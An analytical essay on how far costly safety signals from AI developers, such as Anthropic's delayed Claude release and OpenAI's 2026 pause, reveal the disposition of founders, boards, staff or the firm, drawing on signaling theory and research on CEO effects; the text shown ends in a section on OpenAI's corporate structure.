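# Whose disposition a corporate safety signal reveals: founders, boards, staff or the firm

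## What a costly signal says, and about whom

A costly signal is an action or pledge that requires a sacrifice, which makes it less worthwhile for a sender who lacks the quality being signaled. Economists use the idea to explain why employers value degrees, and scholars of international relations use it to explain why governments move troops in a crisis. More recently, researchers have applied it to companies that build AI systems. Outsiders want to know whether such a company has a safety disposition, meaning a stable readiness to give up profit, speed or power to reduce the risks of its products. They cannot observe that readiness directly, so they make inferences about it from actions such as delaying a release or pausing a project.

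In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a report on costly signals in AI, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Two of its three case studies concern governments. The third covers how private developers release large language models, and it compares OpenAI, which had published a "system card" describing the risks of its model GPT-4, with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude. They thought the delay worked better as a signal. Anthropic, they wrote, was "showing its willingness" to avoid frantic corner-cutting when it waited until another company had a similarly capable product on the market. The comparison later caused a quarrel inside OpenAI, where Toner sat on the board.

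Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave much the same account in podcast remarks that NDTV reported. He said the company had an early Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and "chose not to release" it for fear of starting an arms race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT was already out. Amodei thinks the delay gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He is an interested party, and nobody can check how well an earlier Claude would have sold. Still, the delay is about as clear an example of a costly safety signal as the industry offers.

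"Anthropic" in that sentence could refer to several different senders. Amodei's own word is "we", which could mean Amodei alone, a handful of founders, a board that let them forgo the revenue, or researchers who would have objected to a launch. It could also refer to something lasting in the company that would have produced the same delay under another chief executive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) lists questions an analyst has to settle, including whether the senders are organizations, individual developers or even the AI systems themselves. The sender is the person or group whose choice produced the signal, which need not be the company named in the announcement.

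### How a cost can carry information

The standard model comes from *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them, given that words alone are poor evidence. Employers can learn from something that applicants choose to acquire, such as education, so long as it costs the productive ones less in money, time or effort. If education cost everybody the same, everybody would respond to the same wage offer by getting the same amount, and the employer would learn nothing.

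In Spence's example, a Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and pays a cost of y for y units of education. A Group II worker is worth 2 and pays only y/2. Education does not make either more productive. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* units belongs to Group II, so it offers those people a wage of 2 and everyone else a wage of 1. Applicants therefore have reason to get either no education or exactly y* units. A Group I worker gets none if 1 > 2 − y*, which holds when y* is above 1. A Group II worker gets y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which holds when y* is below 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, then, only Group II workers get y* units, and the employer's belief is correct.

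A signal is informative only if sending it would cost a sender who lacks the disposition it is meant to show more than that sender would gain. In a hypothetical example, delaying an AI release costs a developer $100 million in lost sales, but the resulting reputation for caution brings in $60 million through customers, recruits and goodwill among regulators. A developer indifferent to risk would lose $40 million by waiting, so it releases. A developer willing to pay $50 million to avoid the risk comes out $10 million ahead by waiting, so it delays, and the delay distinguishes it from the first. If the reputation were worth $120 million, both would wait, and the delay would no longer distinguish them.

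Spence's model of job applicants fits AI companies imperfectly. His employer hires repeatedly, sees how people perform and corrects mistaken beliefs, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers and they may face a real test only once. Spence also restricts the model to signallers who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation. AI developers can build one, so a company that expects to ask for the public's trust for many years may be cautious now simply as an investment in its reputation.

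A footnote in Spence's paper bears more directly on whose trait a signal shows. Signalling costs can fall with one kind of ability but not another, so the same certificate can be informative to employers in one line of work and useless in another. Waiting is easier for people who care about risk, but it is also easier for a company that has patient investors or expects to earn little from consumers anyway. An observer who sees a delay learns that somebody found waiting worthwhile, but still has to work out who and why.

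### Cheap talk and four kinds of cost

Much of what companies tell the public about safety costs them nothing. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that safety comes first is engaging in cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Such talk can still be useful. Farrell shows that when a market has room for only one firm, potential entrants can partly coordinate by announcing their plans. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. But careful and careless developers both gain from a reputation for care, so both have a reason to say the same things about safety. Rosenstock holds that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because they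 would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct to do so.

A cost can make a statement more credible, and that cost can take several forms. Imbrie and colleagues use a scheme that the political scientist Kai Quek developed for threats between states. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and by whether the cost depends on what happens afterwards. The combinations give four kinds of cost, shown here with AI examples from the CSET report.

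| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, since only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Investment in large testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, since a sender who follows through recovers some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

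Quek also tested how persuasive each kind is. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatened war over a piece of territory, with a signal that cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a signal with a cost of 2 was no more credible than one with a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 raised credibility considerably. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2. These results show what people find convincing, not what is true. The participants also judged Country X as a single actor, so the experiment did not address who inside X had made the threat.

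Quek points out that most real signals mix several kinds of cost, and the Claude delay is an example. Imbrie and colleagues classed it as an installment cost because Anthropic stood to lose future revenue that it could not win back. By the time they wrote, however, the months of waiting were over and that part of the loss was sunk. The delay may also tie Anthropic's hands, because a company that keeps telling the story of how it waited has more to lose, at least in embarrassment, if it later rushes.

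The kinds of cost also differ in what they imply about later managers. A sunk cost is evidence about the people who incurred it and puts no pressure on their successors. Breaking a public promise can embarrass whoever is in office at the time, even if they didn't make it. Someone has to keep paying installments, so each payment is partly new evidence about whoever controls the budget at the time, unless a contract requires it.

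### From a signal to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signal should move an observer. The calculation starts from the base rate, the share of comparable leaders or firms that have the disposition before anyone sees a signal. Take 100 senders, of whom 30 are safety-minded. If 80% of the safety-minded send the signal, that makes 24. If 20% of the other 70 send it too, for publicity or by imitation, that makes 14. An observer who sees the signal is therefore looking at one of 38 senders, 24 of whom are safety-minded:

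(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The signal roughly doubles the probability, from 0.3 to 0.63. These inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the base rate is 0.1, the result is about 0.31. If the base rate stays at 0.3 but half of the other senders imitate the signal, it is about 0.41.

This calculation is the same whether the "sender" is the chief executive, the board or the company as a whole. An observer who reads 0.63 as the probability that *the firm* cares about safety is therefore assuming that the disposition belongs to the firm.

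### Telling the leader from the firm

The assumption matters because "the chief executive cares" and "the firm cares" predict the same behaviour while the same person is in charge. If the base rate of 0.3 is split equally between them, there is a 0.15 chance that the chief executive cares and the firm would drop its caution without that person, and a 0.15 chance that the firm would be cautious under anybody. The signal has a probability of 0.8 under either hypothesis. After the signal, each hypothesis rises from 0.15 to 0.12/0.38, or about 0.32, and the odds between them are still even.

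More signals of the same sort do not help identify whose disposition they reveal. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave access to selected partners instead, so that defenders could prepare. The episode resembles the Claude delay of 2022, and together the two make it less likely that either was a fluke. But Amodei was chief executive both times, so they do not show whether the disposition was his or the firm's.

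A change of people can separate the hypotheses. Suppose the chief executive leaves and the successor is drawn at random from a population in which 30% are safety-minded. If the disposition belongs to the firm, the chance of a signal on the next suitable occasion is still 0.8. If it left with the old chief executive, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A signal under the successor then favours the firm hypothesis by about 2 to 1, and the absence of one favours the chief-executive hypothesis by about 3 to 1. This evidence is useful but hardly decisive, and real successors are not drawn at random. Boards choose them, sometimes for their likeness to the predecessor, in which case the board may be responsible for the continuity.

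Conflict within a company can also show how its groups' dispositions differ. When executives want to release a product and the board or the researchers want to wait, the outcome shows who wanted caution and who had the power to insist on it. Outsiders can't learn this when everyone agrees, and companies tend to keep their disagreements private.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) meet the same difficulty when they consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Signalling models usually give each sender a fixed "type", but they object that the people who make a country's decisions change, as do the aims of those who stay. They call this the type shift problem. In their model, a rival must choose between a preventive war, in which it loses c, and trust, in which it loses a larger amount V if the other side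 exploits its advantage. If a restrained state has a probability p of turning aggressive later, the rival should hold back only if p is at most c/V. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, the rival should not hold back when the chance of a shift is above one in ten, even if the state's signal was entirely truthful when it was sent.

A regulator or customer who relies on a developer's restraint faces a milder version of this choice. The worse the consequences of misplaced trust, the more important it is for them to account for turnover among the people who control the developer. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, accordingly wants outsiders to have evidence of a developer's good intentions today and to see signs early enough to act if it later comes to plan intentional harm.

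The same event can be explained by the dispositions of several different parties. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its model work and slowed the release of a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its preparedness framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities. The pause may reveal the disposition of the leaders, since the chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as something "we always said" the company would do. It may reflect the board and the charter, if written commitments and the directors who oversee them left the executives little choice, though OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. It may reflect the staff, since several senior safety people had already left and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety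 nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. The disposition may also belong to the firm, as part of its organizational identity, which is what members take to be central, distinctive and lasting about their organization. Or the pause may reveal only circumstances, because a run of security incidents, a voluntary federal review and an expected stock market listing could have led almost any management to do the same.

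Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A missing signal is also weak evidence, since ranking the two companies by pauses alone would have put OpenAI ahead that week.

### Who can decide what a company does

How plausible each reading is depends partly on who controlled the company when it sent the signal. Control is the power to decide what the company does, through votes, board seats, office or the ability to walk out. In an ordinary American company, several groups share it.

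Shareholders own the company, elect its directors, and vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the company's founding document. They do not run the business, so a shareholder who dislikes a delayed release cannot order the company to release the product. But shareholders can replace the directors, sell their shares or decline to invest more money. Losing further investment is a serious threat to a company that must keep raising capital to buy computing power. Voting power is not always proportional to investment, because some companies issue shares with extra votes or give another body the right to elect directors.

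The board of directors has legal authority over the company's affairs. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. These powers formally make it the strongest group between shareholder votes. But most directors work part-time and depend on the executives for information, so a board may learn of a safety problem only when management chooses to raise it.

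The executives decide day to day what to train, whom to hire and when to release a model. Delays often begin with them, and they usually write the announcement explaining the delay. They hold this power only while the board keeps them in office.

Employment gives staff no vote, although many hold some shares. Their power comes from being hard to replace. Few people can build a frontier model, and competitors would quickly hire most of them, so a credible threat to leave together can constrain executives, directors and investors. A researcher who resigns alone has much less effect and gives up their influence inside the company.

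The people who choose a sacrifice are often not the ones who bear the loss. An executive who postpones a product spends mostly shareholders' money, and a board that blocks a sale may cost employees much of the value of their shares without losing anything itself. In Spence's model, the choice of education is informative because the same person makes it and bears its cost. If the Claude delay did lose Anthropic the consumer market, it reduced the potential value of shares held by the founders and by investors who may have had no say in it. The delay is better evidence about the founders than about the investors, even though both groups lost potential value.

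## The view that signals reveal the current leaders

The simplest explanation of Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is that Dario Amodei and the other founders feared an arms race and had the power to act on that fear. On this view, a company's attitude to risk is just that of the people who run it. A costly safety signal is then good evidence of how the chief executive and a few close colleagues view risk, but poor evidence of what the company would do under other leaders.

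Management scholars have defended a general version of this view for four decades. In *Upper Echelons*, Hambrick and Mason (1984) proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict an organization's strategies and performance. Executives face more information than they can absorb, so they have to interpret it. The reference chapter *Upper Echelons Theory* says they do so through "highly personalized lenses" that reflect their experience, values and personality. For example, if a test shows that a new AI model can find flaws in banking software, a chief executive who has spent years in security research may see a danger to contain, while one who has spent years funding start-ups may see a product to launch before a competitor does.

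Sceptics reply that technology, markets and habit leave individuals little to decide, so one competent manager would act much like another. Upper echelons researchers partly agree, and expect executives to matter in proportion to their discretion, meaning the range of choices open to them. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) argues that executives have wide discretion over corporate social responsibility, which covers what a company does for employees, communities and the environment beyond what the law requires. Much of what AI developers do about safety is also voluntary.

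### Following managers from firm to firm

An observer of one chief executive at one company cannot separate the executive's influence from the company's. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) addressed this problem by studying managers who changed employers. If two firms depart from their usual behaviour in the same direction while the same manager works there, the manager is a plausible cause.

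They began with large American companies between 1969 and 1999, and kept those where at least one top executive also appeared at another company in the data, with at least three years at each. This gave them about 600 firms and slightly over 500 managers, of whom 117 went from one chief executive's post to another. For each policy, such as research spending or dividends, they estimated an equation:

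y_it = α_t + γ_i + βX_it + λ_CEO + λ_CFO + λ_Others + ε_it

Here y_it is the policy of firm i in year t. The term α_t captures whatever affected all firms that year, γ_i captures the firm's lasting traits, X_it covers changing conditions such as cash flow and size, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The three λ terms are the personal effects of chief executives, chief financial officers and other senior managers. Bertrand and Schoar did not estimate personal effects for managers who never changed firms, because those effects cannot be separated from γ_i.

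Adding the managers to the equation increased the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average. Bertrand and Schoar then tested whether managers took their peculiarities with them to a new firm. They used the amount by which the first firm deviated from its expected policy under a manager to predict the deviation at the second firm. As a placebo test, they repeated the exercise as if the manager had joined the second firm three years before the real date.

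| Policy | Variation explained without managers | Variation explained with managers | Carry-over to the second firm | Carry-over in the placebo test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 78% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Dividends | 65% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Debt | 39% | 41% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Capital investment | 91% | 96% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
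| Return on assets | 72% | 77% | 0.31 | 0.02 |

If a manager's first firm spent one unit more on research than expected, the second tended to spend 0.65 units more. The placebo figures are close to zero, so the second firm generally changed its policies only after the manager arrived. Of these policies, research spending is most like safety spending, because a company pays now for an uncertain benefit later. It carried over well from one firm to the next, while capital investment hardly carried over. Some of the differences between managers were large. A firm with a manager at the 75th percentile earned a return on assets about six percentage points higher than a firm with one at the 25th.

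Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured managers' causal effects. A board that wants to expand the firm will look for a manager with a record of expanding, so the newcomer's "style" is partly the board's plan. The placebo test makes it unlikely that the change was already under way, but the board may have waited for the right person before starting it. The same problem affects later work such as *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020), which also tracked managers who changed firms and found personal effects on a firm's exposure to market-wide risk.

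### Executives' lives and their companies' social scores

Studies of corporate social responsibility, a subject closer to ethics than dividends and acquisitions are, attribute much more of the variation between companies to chief executives. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019), in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attributed 59% of the variation in companies' social responsibility scores to the identity of the chief executive and 23% to the firm. Davidson's (2016) summary of an earlier version, under the same title, gave 63% and 20%, and reported that the chief executive's share was above half even for the product safety score alone.

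They then proposed materialism as a trait that might explain the difference, and measured it by ownership of expensive cars, boats and houses. Scores rose when a frugal chief executive replaced a materialistic one and fell after the reverse change. Scores also fell when a sitting chief executive acquired more luxuries. However, materialism accounted for only about 15% of the chief executive's effect. The changes after a replacement might also reflect the board's views, since a board that has lost interest in social responsibility might prefer a different kind of leader.

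Boards seem unlikely to choose chief executives for the sex of their children. In *Shaped by Their Daughters*, Cronqvist and Yu (2017) studied 416 chief executives of S&P 500 companies and their 1,084 children, using data from 1992 to 2012. They expected that raising a daughter would make an executive more attentive to other people's interests. After they adjusted for industry, family size and other characteristics, companies whose chief executive had a daughter had social ratings about 9.1% higher than the median firm's. That is roughly a quarter of the difference they associated with having a woman as chief executive. The estimate was similar when they looked only at changes of chief executive within the same firm.

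Parents can influence their mix of sons and daughters by deciding when to stop having children, so Cronqvist and Yu also examined firstborn daughters separately. Their estimate of the extra spending, 10.4% of net income a year for the median firm, is surprisingly high and deserves some suspicion. But the study has an advantage over work on movers because having a daughter is not a qualification for the job. A link between daughters and company policy therefore suggests that private values influence the company even when the board hasn't asked for them.

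Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is ESG a Managerial Style?*, studied chief executives who had worked for nonprofit organizations, a background that boards can see and may well want. Such people ran about 8% of the 1,500 companies in a broad American index in 2000 and nearly 35% in 2019. The same firm's social responsibility score was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher under a chief executive with nonprofit experience. Because companies can inflate their ratings, the researchers also checked measures that are harder to fake, and found that firms with these chief executives released less toxic pollution and had more satisfied employees. Boards were partly responsible, since a firm was more likely to appoint such a chief executive if the outgoing one had the same background or if the board had a social responsibility committee.

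### When chance removes the chief executive

To remove the board's influence, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) studied departures that nobody planned at a large set of American companies. If chief executives impose personal styles, losing one unexpectedly should make policy vary more than usual, upwards at some firms and downwards at others. Their paper, *Managers with and without Style*, found no unusual variability. Policies did change abnormally after departures that the firm had chosen, and the changes were larger where the board was likely to have more candidates. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce inferred that leaders can alter policy, but that boards anticipate the changes when appointing them. They also found no sign that managers carried their styles between employers, which directly contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

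The null result covered basic business decisions. An earlier draft of the study used 8,615 firms between 1990 and 2007 and found no significant abnormal changes in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability after managers' deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements. Small (2011) posted the researchers' summary of that draft in *Managers Who Lack Style*.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) also challenged the statistics behind the mover studies in *Revisiting managerial "style"*. They tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar and got generally weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where those managers had never worked, and the imaginary careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. A model with hundreds of manager-specific terms can fit a lot of noise, so much of what looked like style may have been noise.

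Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, defends the method, though his defence does not confirm any particular finding made with it. He built artificial data in which individuals affected their firms, and applied the same shuffling test. When few people changed firms, shuffling them often left the explanatory power intact, so a researcher would have wrongly dismissed the effects he had built in. Carow recommends comparing the result of each shuffle with what a simulation of the same data would produce if personal effects existed.

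A larger study of deaths helps to reconcile the evidence. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Fee and his colleagues had only 109 deaths and did not separate sudden ones from those that followed an illness. Jenter and his colleagues agree that average performance hardly changes, but they found that sudden deaths were followed by unusually large improvements and declines, which cancel out in an average. Return on assets shifted by an extra 1.3 percentage points in one direction or the other, at companies whose median return was 6.0%. Performance became especially erratic after founders died. Investors seemed to expect this, as share prices fell by an average of 5.9% when a young founder died suddenly and rose by 7.0% when an old one did.

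Their evidence on policy is weaker than their evidence on performance. Sudden deaths significantly widened the spread of changes in dividends, cash holdings and sales growth, but not in the other four policies they examined, which included investment and research spending. A safety disposition would show up in policy, whereas profitability may change under a new chief executive simply because one of the two was better at the job.

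Wernicke and his co-authors ran the most direct test for social responsibility. They followed 1,199 chief executives at 819 American firms from 1993 to 2015 and compared each one with what that person had inherited. In their example, a firm scores 5, 10 and 12 under three successive leaders. The usual method credits the second leader with 1 point, the difference from the firm's average of 9, while theirs credits 5 points, the difference from the first leader. On this basis, chief executives accounted for 29.8% of the variation in social responsibility, inherited conditions at the firm for 33.8%, and industry and calendar year for about 4% each. The chief executive's share was 32.7% in industries that leave managers more discretion and 27.0% in those that leave them less. It was still 26.9% in 359 changes of leadership that the researchers classed as outside the firm's choice.

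That last figure is the best reply to Fee and his colleagues, but it has two weaknesses. First, Wernicke and his co-authors treated the retirement of a chief executive aged 63 to 71 at a profitable firm as something the firm did not choose, although boards often plan such successions for years. Second, a statistical term for each chief executive also includes the effect of anything else that changed when that person took office and lasted as long as their tenure, such as a new board or a shift in public opinion.

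Cai and his colleagues partly address the first of these problems by looking at departures caused by sudden death, ill health or personal reasons. Scores fell at firms that replaced a chief executive who had nonprofit experience with one who had none, compared with firms where neither leader had such experience. The fall was steeper where the board had few replacements to choose from, as one would expect if the departed leader had been the source of the higher score.

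The claim that a company's choices are simply its leader's choices therefore fits the evidence poorly for investment and borrowing, and somewhat better for social responsibility. How much of the variation is attributed to the leader rather than the firm depends heavily on the method. If the shares of variation are used as rough starting odds, the figures from Wernicke and his co-authors give nearly even odds between the chief executive and the inherited firm, close to the even split assumed in the earlier calculation. Those from Davidson and his co-authors give odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the chief executive. A share of variation is not a probability, and ratings for diversity or pollution do not measure willingness to delay a powerful AI model. Still, giving the firm all the credit for a costly choice ignores a good deal of evidence. The mistake is likely to be worse at a company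 whose founder is still in charge, especially if the founder holds supervoting shares.

### Reputations of leaders and of states

Scholars of international relations have a similar dispute about resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a crisis. When a government backs down, its next adversary may conclude that the country lacks resolve or only that its current leader does. Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith's *Honest Threats* (2002) models the consequences of each belief. In the model, leaders who are caught bluffing lose their reputation for honesty. If foreigners attach that reputation to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove a leader who has bluffed, because the successor starts with a clean record. Leaders who expect to lose office for bluffing bluff less, so foreigners can believe more of what they say. If foreigners attach the reputation to the country, replacing the leader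 does not restore it, and leaders no longer have this reason to avoid bluffing.

Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith developed the same idea for cooperation in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-Specific Punishments* (2000) and in the book *Punishing the Prince* (2008). A government can refuse to deal with a leader who cheated it and resume cooperation as soon as someone else takes over. The threat works best against leaders whose people can easily replace them.

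If regulators, customers and researchers blame a broken safety promise on the chief executive personally, the board can recover their trust by dismissing that person. A chief executive who knows this has a stronger reason to keep the promise. Tying reputation to the leader can therefore make a safety pledge more credible today, provided that the board has the power to dismiss the leader. But it also makes the pledge less useful for predicting how the company will behave under a successor, who inherits neither the blame for the predecessor's broken promises nor the credit for the kept ones.

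In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth report two survey experiments on how people assign reputations, one about unnamed countries and one about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. The effects on reputation were large for countries and moderate for leaders, and a leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision. These experiments separated the leader from the country, which Quek's did not, but like Quek's they measure only what observers infer.

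The finding about influence is also a sensible rule for judging companies. If a founder alone can set a release date, that date reflects on the founder. The finding that countries earn larger reputations than their leaders may not apply to companies. A country keeps its territory, its neighbours and most of its army when a president leaves, which gives its conduct some continuity. An AI developer can replace its directors, main investors and much of its senior staff in a few years.

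### The group that left OpenAI in 2020

One episode in the AI industry resembles a mover study. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving, and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project. They founded Anthropic the following year. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He evidently believed that the group would keep its priorities at a new firm.

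There is some evidence that safety signals reveal the disposition of a company's current leaders. In February 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and did not release it until November. Three years later Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive, held back Claude. Both delays put the companies at some disadvantage.

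OpenAI kept sending such signals after the group left. It spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and it paused some of its work in August 2026. On the probabilities used earlier, the Claude delay favours the people who left as the source of the 2019 caution by about 2 to 1, and the GPT-4 testing favours something that stayed at OpenAI by the same margin. The two observations cancel out if only one party can have been the source, and they fit best with both having been cautious. The GPT-4 testing also doesn't point clearly to OpenAI as an institution, because Sam Altman was its chief executive both before and after the departure.

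The departure is a strong signal about the individuals, because they clearly sent it themselves and gave up senior positions at a leading laboratory to do so. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic. Bertrand and Schoar could separate a manager from a firm because the firm had also operated under other people, and Anthropic never has. The disposition may also belong to the founders as a group rather than to Amodei alone, since several of them moved together. If so, it could survive the loss of any one member. Hambrick and Mason's theory was about top managers as a group, which is more plausible for a company with several active founders than a theory about a single dominant leader.

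The group was also self-selected. Its members left OpenAI over the company's direction, so Anthropic started with an unusual concentration of people who disagreed with OpenAI. Later recruits joined a large, well-known business for a wider range of reasons. The founders' plans were not fixed either. OpenAI announced that the new project would probably focus less on products, but Anthropic went on to sell them.

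### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put their names to a more recent signal on November 30, 2026. They proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would move over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which they took from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

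So far this is mostly talk, because the limits depend on an agreement among competitors, and OpenAI gives up nothing until there is one. The proposal does constrain the two people who wrote it a little, since they would look foolish if they later opposed its limits. Under an agreement OpenAI would give up more, but how much more depends on how the limits measure capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. If Kaplan is right, a developer indifferent to risk could stay within the limits on paper while giving up little, and compliance would not distinguish it from a careful developer.

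Altman and Brockman helped found OpenAI and hold two of its highest offices, so their views are a reasonable guide to what the company will argue for while they remain. Pachocki's contribution suggests that at least one other senior person takes the idea seriously. If OpenAI adopted a limit before its rivals did, or wrote one into its preparedness framework so that a later chief executive would have to revoke it publicly, that would be evidence about the company itself. As things stand, a successor who had signed nothing could let the proposal lapse by not mentioning it.

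## The view that signals reveal the board and the charter

Altman and Brockman's proposal lapses if a successor ignores it, but a company's legal purpose stays in its charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, until someone with the authority to amend it does so. New directors take on the same duties as those they replace. If those duties put safety ahead of profit, and if the board alone can appoint and dismiss the people who run the company, a delayed release is evidence of what the board will keep requiring of any chief executive.

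Fee, Hadlock and Pierce conclude that boards anticipate a new leader's changes when they appoint that leader, which also fits this view. In Quek's terms, a legal purpose ties hands, and it also binds people who never made the promise. Its credibility depends on whether anyone can enforce it, which varies a great deal between legal forms.

### How the law binds directors

Directors of an American corporation owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. In an ordinary company, they owe these duties to the shareholders, who can sue to enforce them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe the duties to its charitable purpose, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains. Usually only a fellow director or the state attorney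 general can sue to enforce them. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, does not let donors sue, so enforcement falls largely to its attorney general, who has many other cases. The attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

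A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so one that needs more money than donors will give can set up a for-profit subsidiary and sell stakes in that. The nonprofit's directors still control the group and still have a duty to its charitable purpose. The subsidiary can also cap investors' returns. An investor who puts in $10 million under a cap of 100 times can receive at most $1 billion, however much the company earns. A cap like this reduces what investors can gain from the most extreme outcomes, but does little to restrain ordinary commercial ambition. Microsoft, for example, invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and a cap of 100 times that would have been $1.3 trillion.

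A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The people affected cannot sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue.

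Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue will find it hard to win. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. If a board read its risk team's warning about a new model, debated it properly and released the model anyway, a judge would very probably let the decision stand, as they would if the board had chosen to wait. Some scholars therefore consider the public benefit corporation nearly redundant, since directors of ordinary companies enjoy similar deference. The form permits directors to sacrifice profit but does not require them to. If a public benefit corporation delays a model, its legal form helps explain why the directors were free to do so, but they must have had some other reason for wanting to.

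### OpenAI's first two structures

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its original purpose clause committed it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to releasing that technology as open source "when applicable". The clause did not mention safety.

The best-known safety promise is in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the company's founding document. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

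Keeping that promise would be an enormous sacrifice, because OpenAI would have to abandon the race just as the prize came within reach. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would presumably decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. As a costly signal, then, the promise relied mostly on the embarrassment OpenAI would face for breaking it. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 omit the promise. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who monitor OpenAI's legal commitments, reported that the 2018 document, including the promise, was still on the company's website in September. A reader of both documents cannot tell whether OpenAI still considers itself bound.

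By 2019 OpenAI needed more capital than donations would supply, so it created a capped-profit subsidiary. On its website, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over profit, and OpenAI said that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not investors. The nonprofit's board remained in control and could dismiss the chief executive. It did so in November 2023 and reversed the dismissal within days.

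### The recapitalization of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and coordinated it with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

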